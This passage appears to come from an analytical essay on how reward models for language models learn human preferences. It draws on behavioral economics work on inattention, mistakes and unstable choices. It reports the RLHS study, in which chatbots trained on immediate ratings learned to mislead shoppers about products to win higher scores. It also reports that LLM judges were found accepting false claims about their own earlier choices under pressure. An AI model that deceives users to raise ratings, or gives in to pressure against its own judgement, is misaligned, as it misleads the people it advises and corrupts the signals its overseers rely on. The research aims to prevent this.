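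People can respond to a fact on an uncluttered screen but respond little to a similar fact in a crowded store aisle. Labels collected for a reward model under ideal conditions may therefore show what people would choose if informed, but predict poorly what users will click on.

### Judging a reply after its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the hindsight standard to language models. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see what each product offered, but the shopper had to ask.

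When a shopper rates this advice at the end of the conversation, she has to predict how the purchase will turn out. Roughly,

immediate value = sum over possible facts of (her belief in each) × (how well things go if it is true).

A chatbot can raise the value a shopper expects from a purchase by recommending a better television, or by making her believe that a bad one is good. On the researchers' scale, buying nothing is worth 0, buying something that lacks the needed feature is worth −1, and buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1. Suppose the shopper needs 8K and no television in the store has it. An honest chatbot tells her so, and she buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest one makes her 90% confident that the cheapest set has 8K. She expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and rates the conversation highly, but the purchase is worth −1.

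Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, replaces the shopper's beliefs in the formula with the predictions of a simulator that has no access to the conversation. The evaluator learns how the simulated purchase turned out before giving feedback. The simulator's predictions about televisions may be wrong, but the chatbot can't increase its reward by talking the shopper into false beliefs, because those beliefs don't affect the predictions.

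In simulations that trained a reward model on immediate feedback, the chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose. The researchers then tested two chatbots, each on a separate group of 100 people. They had trained both directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Participants rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could keep or return the item.

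| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they found out what they had bought. The training also affected answers to questions unrelated to shopping. On one test of whether models make up answers, the original model scored 0.41, the version trained with immediate feedback 0.38, and the version trained with hindsight feedback 0.52.

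Bernheim's point about expectations applies to the second row. A chatbot that promises too much disappoints people, so some of the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 may reflect the broken promise more than the television itself. But the value and regret figures don't depend on a rating scale, and they support the same conclusion.

This is good evidence that feedback given too early can teach a model to mislead, and that later feedback can prevent it. It is weaker evidence about human hindsight as a training signal, because a larger language model supplied both the simulated outcomes and the training labels. The researchers also told each participant what to want. The informed choice is mostly a matter of fact for a shopper who needs 8K, but the man with the café has no list of requirements to check the outcome against.

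Simulation may also miss rare disasters. Suppose the faulty backup script loses files only when a copy fails, which happens once in 100 runs. If a developer shows each labeler one simulated run of each script, about 99% of labelers will see two successes. If 55% of those labelers pick the safe script, and everyone who sees a failure picks it, about 55.5% will pick it overall. The developer could deliberately show everyone the failure, but choosing which outcomes people see gives her considerable influence over their verdict.

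### When information persuades

Allcott and Taubinsky can treat their results as a measure of inattention only if the information they provided was what they call a "pure nudge". A pure nudge informs everyone who was uninformed, draws their full attention to energy costs, and does nothing else. They say this assumption is perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach.

Xing's formula, log-odds = η + βΔ, shows how an attempt to inform labelers could go wrong. In the earlier example, the safe script is better by 2 (Δ = 2), β is 0.1, and 55% of labelers pick the safe script. Suppose the developer adds a note, written by another AI system, that criticizes the faulty script, and 88% now pick the safe one. The log-odds have risen from 0.2 to 2. The note may have helped labelers see the flaw, raising β to 1. Or they may have trusted its confident tone without checking the scripts, in which case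 β is still 0.1 and the note has raised η by 1.8. A note that persuades by tone would work just as well if it criticized a safe script.

The developer could test the notes by writing equally confident ones about flaws that do not exist. If labelers reject the scripts with these notes too, the notes are persuading them more than informing them. Xing argues that aids to human oversight are valuable to the extent that they raise β on the comparisons that matter, and a higher share of correct answers does not by itself show that an aid has done so.

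Allcott and Taubinsky also checked whether people were trying to please the experimenters. Some of the people who read about energy costs also read that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up, which made it less obvious what the experimenters hoped they would buy. The effect on willingness to pay was statistically indistinguishable with and without these negative facts, which makes that explanation less likely. However, a bar chart comparing $56 with $16 could still have led people to give energy costs too much weight.

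Asking labelers for their reasons might also help. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, argues that a preference is more informative when it comes with reasons. But Wu's participants readily justified replies they had rejected, so a plausible reason doesn't guarantee that the labeler noticed the relevant fact.

### Attention that stays partial

No experiment gives people all the relevant information and gets their full attention. The online lightbulb study gave participants a recording of the text, a chart, and a question about how much money the fluorescent bulb would save. On the first attempt, 64% typed the correct answer, $40. The researchers told the answer to those who also missed it on a second try, and 11% still did not type it. Leaving these people out changed the estimated effect by only 4%, but typing the correct number is a fairly low standard for being informed.

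Informed choices may also still be biased. After reading the information, more people than expected were willing to pay only between $2 less and $4 more for the fluorescent bulb. Allcott and Taubinsky estimate this excess at about 38% of the informed group. If these people had counted the $40 saving in full, their dislike of the bulb would have had to offset it almost exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence. They may have expected to break the bulb or throw it away early, in which case they were right to count only a small saving. Or they may have had a bias that the information did not remove.

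Whether banning incandescent bulbs would help consumers depends on whether the people who made these choices were informed enough. If the informed choices are taken as correct, a ban would make consumers worse off, by 41% of the benefit that incandescent buyers believe they get from having the bulbs available. In a rough calculation that treats the unexplained group as still biased, the ban makes consumers better off, by 114% of that benefit.

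A defender of the view can reply that an ideal may be useful even if nobody reaches it. That seems right when more attention keeps moving choices in the same direction. If 55% of labelers pick the safe script after thirty seconds, 75% after ten minutes and 95% after running it, a developer can be fairly confident that fully informed labelers would pick the safe script. She can be less confident when choices change direction as people learn more, or when learning more takes so long that the time itself becomes a drawback.

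Gabriel notes that aligning AI with informed preferences means applying a corrective filter to observed preferences, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. Somebody has to decide which facts were missing. If the question is whether to have surgery, one doctor might show the labeler survival statistics and another might introduce her to former patients. Both kinds of information are relevant, but she might choose differently after each.

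### Deliberation that changes the preference

Reflection can also change what a person wants. Suppose a user who likes short, cheerful books asks a chatbot for something to read on the train. A developer then asks him to spend a month reading criticism before judging the chatbot's suggestions again, and by the end he prefers long, difficult novels. He may have had this taste all along, or the month may have given it to him. In the second case, a reward model trained on his later judgement would favour his new taste over the one he had when he asked for a recommendation.

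*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, and that preferences are therefore useful evidence about those things but not a target in themselves. If so, people would continue to construct their preferences as they reflected, and the preferences they ended up with could depend on which reasons came up.

A developer can check for this by giving similar people the same facts and arguments in different orders. With the backup scripts, everyone who understands the flaw should make the same choice, whether they hear about the layout or the deleted files first. With the café, some people might choose caution and others might take the chance, depending on whether they first thought about their savings or about how they wanted to spend their lives.

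## The view that there may be no settled preference to recover

The man with the café idea might know all the facts and still give different answers depending on what he thinks about first. A developer who corrects his choices for inattention, or asks what he would choose if fully informed, assumes that one of those answers is closer to what he really wants. The fifth view is that he may have no settled preference beyond those answers, in which case a developer who reports having recovered one has invented it.

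### Which price is the mistake?

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes a method it calls preference purification, which many behavioral economists use. When someone's choices conflict, the economist treats some of them as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. A developer who estimates a labeler's inattention to remove its effect is doing something very similar.

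One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and decided at which prices they would sell it back. The choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12, and the sellers at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference is hard to defend. But that does not settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and neither group had missed a fact.

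One argument for this view concerns Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find out which he really prefers, we might imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this knowledge settles which is better, he will choose that one wherever it is placed. But it may not settle the question, and he would then still feel Joe's inclination towards whichever is in front. Following that inclination would break no rule of good reasoning, so his choices could depend on the display just as Joe's do, even though he overlooks nothing.

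If rationality required a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up to satisfy that rule, so it would not be a ranking that Joe had all along.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats people as if they had an inner rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists do not believe this literally, but their method depends on people having a hidden capacity for consistent judgement, and psychology offers no evidence of one. There is no particular reason to expect the slow, reflective system in two-system theories of the mind to produce a complete ranking by itself, though some might identify it with this capacity. That system evolved later than the fast, automatic one and seems mainly to help it when it gets into difficulty.

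### Attention that changes the weights

In a second article, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) add a point that applies directly to the attention multiplier. To explain why choices change with the display, a psychologist has to show how attention affects the weight a person gives to each feature. Calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

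Suppose reply A to the café question is better than reply B by 2 on accuracy and worse by 3 on encouragement. If the man gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and encouragement 0.3, A leads by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If he gives each a weight of 0.5, B leads by 0.5. In Xing's formula, the multiplier β can scale Δ up or down but cannot change its sign, so the formula can account for this reversal only by counting part of it as a default. That assumes one pair of weights is the right one. If more attention doubled both weights, it would double the gap but leave the same reply ahead.

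Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy suppliers may sell the same product under different tariffs, and a customer who picks a more expensive one has presumably made a mistake, because which bill is lower does not depend on how anyone sees them. The faulty backup script is a similar case. Anyone who backs up a folder wants the files to survive, and running the scripts would show which one keeps them. The critique is therefore a weak objection to correcting for a missed fact of this kind, but a much stronger objection to correcting how much weight people give to warmth, brevity or caution.

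### Can Joe's regrets settle it?

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that the critics had made three separate complaints: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. He also argued that we can sometimes tell what matters most to Joe without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health probably matters more to him than sweets. Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias.

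Infante and colleagues answer that Joe regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. If he had brought too little money for the cake and taken fruit instead, he might equally have regretted the fruit while he was in the cafeteria. Asking him which setting reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on the setting. The researchers also doubt that anyone knows what an unbiased experiment would look like. People sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher money value on the one they rejected, and neither the choice nor the valuation is obviously the biased one. Developers could face the same problem when side-by-side comparisons and numerical ratings disagree.

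Hausman's argument seems stronger if Joe regrets the cake almost everywhere except at the counter. But then the argument relies on counting settings, and Bernheim and Rangel pointed out that there is no natural way to count them.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a later defense of purification that relies on structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on how she reasons. This defense does not need an inner reasoner, but coherence alone does not determine a price for the mug. Someone who valued it at $3.12 in both settings would be as coherent as someone who valued it at $7.12 in both.

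The statistician Leonard Savage met this problem in his own choices. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. If u is utility and getting nothing has utility 0, his first preference implies

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million),

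and his second implies the reverse. Savage accepted that one of them had to go. He considered a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, found that he preferred the certain sum, and reversed his second preference to match. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but no reason to think it was the only correct way out. Savage reached preferences he could live with, which does not show that he had held them from the start.

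### Four kinds of answer

Psychologists and political scientists have long suspected that people answer questions without consulting a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues recount two classic findings. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related, as if many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. In 1995 Paul Slovic argued that people construct preferences when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than drawing on a complete ranking they already have.

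Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to the labels used for reward models, and distinguish four kinds of response:

| Response | What lies behind it | Typical sign | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands an answer | Widely different ratings of the same bland item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever stands out | Ratings that change with equivalent wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
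| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | Illogical ratings, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen labelers |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | Stable ratings that fit related attitudes and predict behavior | Train on it and allow for disagreement |

To tell them apart, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the replies, or ask about other items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues treat two ratings on a 100-point scale as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other. None of the repetition tests can detect a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive, because her answers are consistent. Detecting her misreading would take interviews or comparisons between groups.

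### What they found in two datasets

The researchers looked for people who had rated very similar items more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, they differed by that much in 36% of 673 pairs. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and was 55% in a wider pool of 43,933 pairs.

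In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies by the same model to the same prompt. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the question.

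The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but this result is less informative because they used the type of content to help decide the category. They acknowledge that the classification was interpretive and that others might sort borderline cases differently. The person who rated the greeting may also have used the scale differently each time, a problem Bernheim warned about in reports of happiness.

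For PluriHarms, researchers compared the ratings that up to 100 people gave to seven pairs of prompts. They considered three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, but for these pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, but in 8% of cases people rated the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, about 13% also gave inconsistent scores to reworded items.

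The result with the clearest consequences for reward models concerns whole groups of raters. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings.

Most people averaged below 1, so their ratings had more structure than chance. Those below the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than those above it. The researchers then simulated majority votes by five raters on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they instead give counts of 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

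This ratio does not measure whether anyone changed her mind. Suppose one person rates five privacy prompts, from a question about executives' degrees to a request for help with stalking, at 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. Another rates all five at 90. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the first has a high ratio and the second has a ratio of zero, although the first has probably read more carefully. Dropping the first rater would raise the average harm rating and could flip some labels for the worse. Dropping half the raters at random would also flip some labels. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but it is weak evidence that the excluded raters had no preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

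### What inconsistency can prove

Suppose a labeler judges the same pair twice and picks the better reply with probability p each time, independently. She gives the same answer both times with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

In the example of the backup scripts, p was 55%, so the first labeler would repeat her answer 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who had no preference and picked at random. Yet she cares a good deal about losing files and failed to spot the flaw. Repeating the question therefore cannot show whether a labeler has no preference, has missed a fact, or finds the two options nearly equal.

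The reactor prompts illustrate the difficulty. A rater who knows little about reactors may not have realized that the second request was as dangerous as the first, but she presumably has a firm preference about reactor accidents.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and type of content. But such checks mainly detect people who are not doing the task. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers nearly always passed theirs and still overlooked factual errors. The answer about Kanye West is a better candidate for a constructed preference, because it is short, contains nothing that is easy to miss, and could reasonably have been judged either way.

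Consistent choices alone are also weak evidence of a settled preference. A shopper who always takes the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings will pass any repeat test that leaves the display unchanged.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Wu's experiment instead tested whether people notice when they are asked to defend a reply they rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 switches. Wu judged that their reasons fitted the rejected reply in 21% of the switched trials and the reply they had originally picked in 34.5%. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to fit either.

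The 34.5% who spotted the switch are hard to reconcile with the view that nothing lay behind the original choices. These participants had retained something from the first reading, even if it was only a memory of the text. The page also showed only one reply, without a label, so spotting the switch required remembering both the replies and the choice. Testing whether the choices were arbitrary would require asking people to choose again, which Wu lists as future work.

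Wu then trained reward models on a public preference dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected replies in some pairs. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected replies in a small model, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor indicator of the smaller gap. In the small model, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10% of the labels and by 4.5 when he swapped 30%. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the largest.

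That is a useful warning for developers who monitor only accuracy. But in the experiment with people, the switch came after the participant had recorded her choice, so 91% is not an error rate for labels. The training runs show the effect unstable labels would have if they were common, but they don't measure how common such labels are.

Using language models as judges would not avoid the problem. Wu falsely told fifteen of them that they had picked the reply they had actually rejected. Nine almost never accepted this claim while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the earlier answer contained only a label, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When Wu instead urged the models to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These are older models, and current ones may behave differently.

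### Giving people options instead of a ranking

Sugden's alternative is a criterion of opportunity, which Infante and colleagues describe as respecting people's choices without referring to preferences behind them. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want public officials to respect those choices. In *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Collins describes a larger project of replacing utilitarianism in economics with contractarianism, which judges arrangements by whether individuals could agree to them.

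A chatbot built on this idea might offer the café owner-to-be both replies, or let him set how blunt it is. For questions of tone and length, that could spare the developer from deciding what the user really prefers. But some process still has to select two replies from thousands and put one first, and Joe's case suggests that this will affect which one he picks. A choice between two scripts also doesn't help a user much if he can't see that one of them destroys his backup. Someone has to decide which options are fit to offer, and that decision is already a ranking, though a coarser one.

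### Judging by the role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning each AI system with norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, and a more specialized system with the standards of its particular job. For the question about taking two medicines together, the norm might require a warning about dangerous interactions, whether or not labelers enjoy reading it.

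Judging replies against agreed norms works well when preferences are missing, because a labeler with no feelings about either reply can still check whether it includes a required warning. But a reply that meets the norm must still rank above one that does not, and an inattentive labeler can misjudge whether a reply meets the norm as easily as she can misjudge its quality. The stakeholders also have to agree on what to do when norms conflict, such as when a full list of warnings makes an answer unreadable. If their views depend on which example they discuss first, the negotiation will be unstable, as the labels were.

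### Asking which values are wiser

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences don't distinguish values from impulses, addictions and social pressure. Economists try to separate them by excluding choices made under certain conditions or asking what people would choose with full information, but a list of preferences doesn't determine which conditions to exclude or which information counts. Making those decisions requires a view about what is good for people. Edelman and colleagues would rather state such views openly, using what they call thick models of value. These models represent what a value is about, why someone holds it and how it relates to other values.

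Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in a good response. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up attending to whether the girl has a chance to talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another, and an algorithm combines these judgements to find the values that rank highest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

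The method answers the complaint that no distribution of attention is correct by asking people which one they endorse. But Joe at the mirror and Joe at the counter might endorse different ones, and an interviewer's suggestions could shape what people say they value, a worry Edelman and colleagues raise about other methods that rely on conversations with an AI system. The method also still requires a judgement about which evaluations to trust, now made openly as a judgement about which values are wiser. It leaves others to turn the winning values into scores for particular replies. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

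### Tidying up without claiming to discover

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, which they call regularization, for economists who want to keep more of the usual framework. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about health risks conflict. She can adjust the answers to fit a standard theory of decisions and use them to choose, without believing that the adjusted preferences were hidden in the patient all along.

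A developer could likewise describe a reward model as a simplification that makes training possible. She would then no longer have to defend a claim about what labelers really want. But when two of their answers conflict, she still has to adjust one, and she needs a reason for choosing which.

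## Which circumstances of a choice should be disregarded

A labeler who picks reply A when A is on the left, and reply B when B is on the left, has given conflicting answers. Most people would treat the effect of position as a distortion, because a user who receives one reply never learns where it appeared on the labeler's screen. Her choice may also depend on the length and appearance of the replies, how much time she has, how tired she is, what she earns and what her instructions tell her to value. These influences are harder to dismiss, and the five views first disagree about how to treat them. Someone who wants to fit revealed choices can include them all. Someone who wants to recover a preference, or to predict an informed choice, has to decide which of them are distortions. A sceptic about settled preferences doubts that any setting is free of distortion.

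### A change of chooser

If an analyst included every circumstance in the description of each option, the labeler's choices would never conflict. She would have chosen "A, on the left, at four o'clock" one time and "B, on the left, at five" another. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that her choices would then be useless, because each option would be available only once and no choice would be a guide to any other.

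Bernheim and Rangel separate the features of an option from the circumstances of choosing it by imagining that someone else takes over the decision. Suppose a planner has to give a woman either a red car or a green one. The car's color doesn't depend on who picks it, so the planner can ask which one she would pick. But a circumstance that belongs to the act of choosing changes when the planner takes over, because the chooser is different. In their example, a person picks x over y when she chooses on the day, and y over x when she chooses the day before. Describing the options as "x, chosen by her on the day" and so on would remove the conflict, but the planner can only offer "x, chosen by the planner", an option she has never faced. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choosing as an ancillary condition and accept that her choices conflict.

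In a 2016 restatement, Bernheim gives the example of Norman, who orders his lunch a week ahead. Norman may order a sandwich if asked at four o'clock, when he is hungry, and a salad if asked at one, when he has just eaten. Bernheim allows that Norman might care about what he ordered and when, as well as about what he eats. He recommends assuming that Norman cares only about what he eats, because a planner who orders for Norman could learn nothing useful from his choices if ordering mattered to him in itself. This makes the assumption convenient but doesn't show that it is true. Norman's hunger at the meal, by contrast, is the same whoever placed the order, and Bernheim and Rangel count it as relevant to welfare.

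### Applying the test to labels

Once training begins, the reward model replaces the labeler, and the user usually gets a single reply. Whether to disregard a circumstance of the labeler's choice therefore depends on how much of it remains without the labeler.

| Circumstance | What is left of it for the user | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Display order | Nothing, if he sees one reply | Disregard |
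| Labeler's time limit | Nothing, though he may be in a hurry himself | Disregard hers, count his |
| Labeler's fatigue | Nothing, though he may be tired himself | Disregard hers, count his |
| Labeler's pay | Nothing | Disregard |
| Written instructions | Nothing he sees, but they set the question she answered | Hold fixed |
| Reply length | All of it | Count in part |
| Formatting | All of it, if his screen shows it the same way | Count in part |

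A developer can disregard a time limit without discarding the choices people made under it. When those choices conflict with unhurried ones, as in the medicine example, the developer needs a further reason to follow either set.

The user's own hurry should count, just as hunger should count in choosing a meal. Someone whose pan is on fire needs an answer he can read in five seconds, so a labeler should prefer the short answer for him even if the labeler has an hour to spare.

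A labeler's written instructions should not be disregarded, even though a strict reading of the test makes them ancillary because the user never sees them. A labeler told to favor the safer reply and one told to favor the friendlier reply are answering different questions, so a developer who pooled their answers would find a conflict where there is none. Bernheim and Rangel had in mind a person choosing for herself, whereas a paid labeler chooses on someone's behalf, and her instructions determine for whom she chooses and by what standard. Differences in wording can still count as ancillary when the standard is the same.

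Length and formatting are the hard cases, because they are part of the reply the user receives. The user has to get through all 900 words of a long reply, and may find a table helpful or annoying. A reward model that ignored length would miss people's real preferences for brevity or detail. But length can also affect the labeler's choice in ways unrelated to the user's experience. The labeler may assume that the longer reply is more thorough, or stop reading halfway and miss an error near the end.

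Xing puts both position and format in the default term η, which covers influences on a choice other than the outputs' value. Position clearly belongs there, but some of the effect of format belongs in Δ, the difference in value. If bullet points raise the log-odds of a choice by 1, and half of that increase comes from making the reply easier to follow, subtracting the full 1 would remove credit for a real improvement.

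Bernheim suggests looking at how a circumstance affects the choice, and treats anything that demonstrably confuses people about the decision as part of the setting. A developer could test for such confusion by padding one of two replies with sentences that add nothing, letting labelers choose between the replies, and then asking which contained more facts. Labelers who credit the padded reply with facts it lacks have misread it. If they know the padding adds nothing and like it anyway, they have expressed a taste, and the test gives no reason to disregard it.

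Labelers' taste may differ from users', since 900 words are easier to read on a labeler's large monitor than on a user's phone. A table that looks neat in the labeling tool may also turn into rows of stray symbols on the user's screen, in which case the labeler judged something the user never receives.

### When a choice can be thrown out

Even if we call the time limit ancillary, we still have to decide whether to follow the hurried choice or the unhurried one. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misperceived what was on offer. They imagine a man who picks x when someone describes two options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or the man is blind, his choice of x is the better guide. A brain scan that revealed damage to his visual processing would support the same conclusion. Bernheim and Rangel use facts like these, which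 are not themselves choices, only to decide which choices to trust.

People can also misperceive their options because they attend to only a few of them, forget relevant facts, forecast badly or learn too slowly from experience. Evidence of this can be as simple as the person saying she overlooked something, or a test of what she knows. Without hard evidence, an analyst can still mark a situation as provisionally suspect and report how excluding it changes the conclusions.

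Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if it was made in a suspect situation and contradicts the person's choices in sound situations. In their example, an American visitor to London looks only to the left before stepping into the road, although he knows that traffic comes from the right. We can tell that he would choose differently if he noticed an oncoming bus, even without a theory of his deeper preferences.

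Bernheim's later version separates what people want from what they believe will get it. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow box, and picks it because she likes bananas better than apples. Bernheim calls her choice between boxes an indirect judgement, and defers to such judgements only when she understands what the boxes contain. Her ranking of the fruits is a direct judgement, and he sees no objective basis for overruling it.

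Her choice is a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking again. Her false memory alone does not make it one, since she may also like pears better than apples. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim's definition avoids this circularity because it depends on what she believed and what she would choose if she knew the facts.

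A hurried labeler doesn't see how the two backup scripts work. If she picks the faulty one and later says "I wish I had picked the other", she may have changed her mind. If she says "I didn't see that it deletes the old backup first, or I would have picked the other", she has identified both the oversight and the choice she would have made without it. A developer can also ask her directly whether either script deletes anything before it checks the new copy. The developer should ask after she has chosen, because the question would draw her attention to the flaw.

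Bernheim requires strong evidence to exclude a choice. He criticizes the supermarket experiment by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, in which demand fell when price tags included sales tax. The researchers treated the choices made with the new tags as the informed ones, but their own survey had shown that shoppers knew about the tax. The tags might have changed how people weighed the cost, for instance by making them think about handing money to the government. Bernheim would want evidence that shoppers don't think of the tax when they buy. By the same standard, a difference between labels given after thirty seconds and labels given after ten minutes does not prove that the quick labels are wrong.

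He offers his study with Ambuehl and Lusardi as a better model. One example compares a $10 investment that grows by 6% a day for fifteen days with a promise of $24 in fifteen days. The two are worth the same, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24. Someone who would pay less for the first is responding to the description, and if he also fails a test on compound interest, there is good reason to exclude his valuation of it. The researchers then taught people about compound interest. Test scores rose and valuations moved in the expected direction, but people were no better off overall, because they had responded indiscriminately to the motivational parts of the lesson. A developer who trains labelers to spot errors runs a similar risk, since labelers who pass the quiz may have become harsher without getting better at spotting errors.

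The exclusion rule also leaves some bad labels in place. Bernheim and Rangel define a person's options by the information available to her. That information includes a flaw in code on her screen, even if she misses it. It doesn't include the fact that a journal article is invented if she has no way to look it up, so choosing a reply that cites the article is not a mistake in their sense. Someone who targets fully informed choice would correct both labels.

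Bernheim also warns against attributing preferences to people that their choices never reveal. If Norman never orders salad under any circumstances, an economist who insists that Norman prefers salad but is always stopped by habit has probably invented the preference. Likewise, if labelers pick the faulty script under every condition a developer tries, she cannot call their choice a mistake by this standard until she finds a condition in which they switch. They might switch if she lets them run both scripts.

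Sometimes nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia. Bernheim and Rangel would then substitute the choices of people who are similar but understand their options. A developer who hires programmers to judge code for beginners does much the same. The similarity matters, though, because programmers may like terse code that beginners cannot follow.

### Asking people which choice should stand

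Bernheim and Rangel reject letting a person whose choices conflict decide which ones should count. The person who picks x on the day and y the day before shows why. If someone asks her in advance which choice to respect, she answers at a distance from the outcome, just as she did when she picked y, so her answer can't settle whether choices made at a distance are the better guide.

More generally, a choice between choices is one more choice situation. Adding it to the data can create new conflicts for P* but cannot remove any, unless the analyst decides that it should take priority over the others. If she asks the person to confirm that priority, she needs another choice to justify the confirmation, and there is no natural place to stop. The answers might also form a cycle, or each level might contradict the one below.

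Following the more common choice doesn't solve the problem either. Besides their earlier objections to it, Bernheim and Rangel note that different ways of counting can favor opposite answers. Suppose a developer collects 100 labels made in thirty seconds each and 10 made in ten minutes each, and the two groups disagree. Counting labels favors the quick ones by ten to one, but counting reading time favors the slow ones by two to one.

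### People who broke rules they had endorsed

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested something close to what Bernheim and Rangel distrust. They offered 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules for consistent choice. One was that if you pick p from p, q and r, you should also pick p from p and q. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose between lotteries for them or to choose themselves. They adopted the rules about 85% of the time, and nonsense versions that reversed each rule's conclusion about 10% of the time.

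Participants then chose among lotteries that the researchers had selected because people in earlier studies had violated the rules when choosing among them. They were then shown each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, and could change either or leave both alone. In 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict unresolved 37% of the time. When they resolved a conflict by changing one or the other, they kept the rule 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the nonsense rules.

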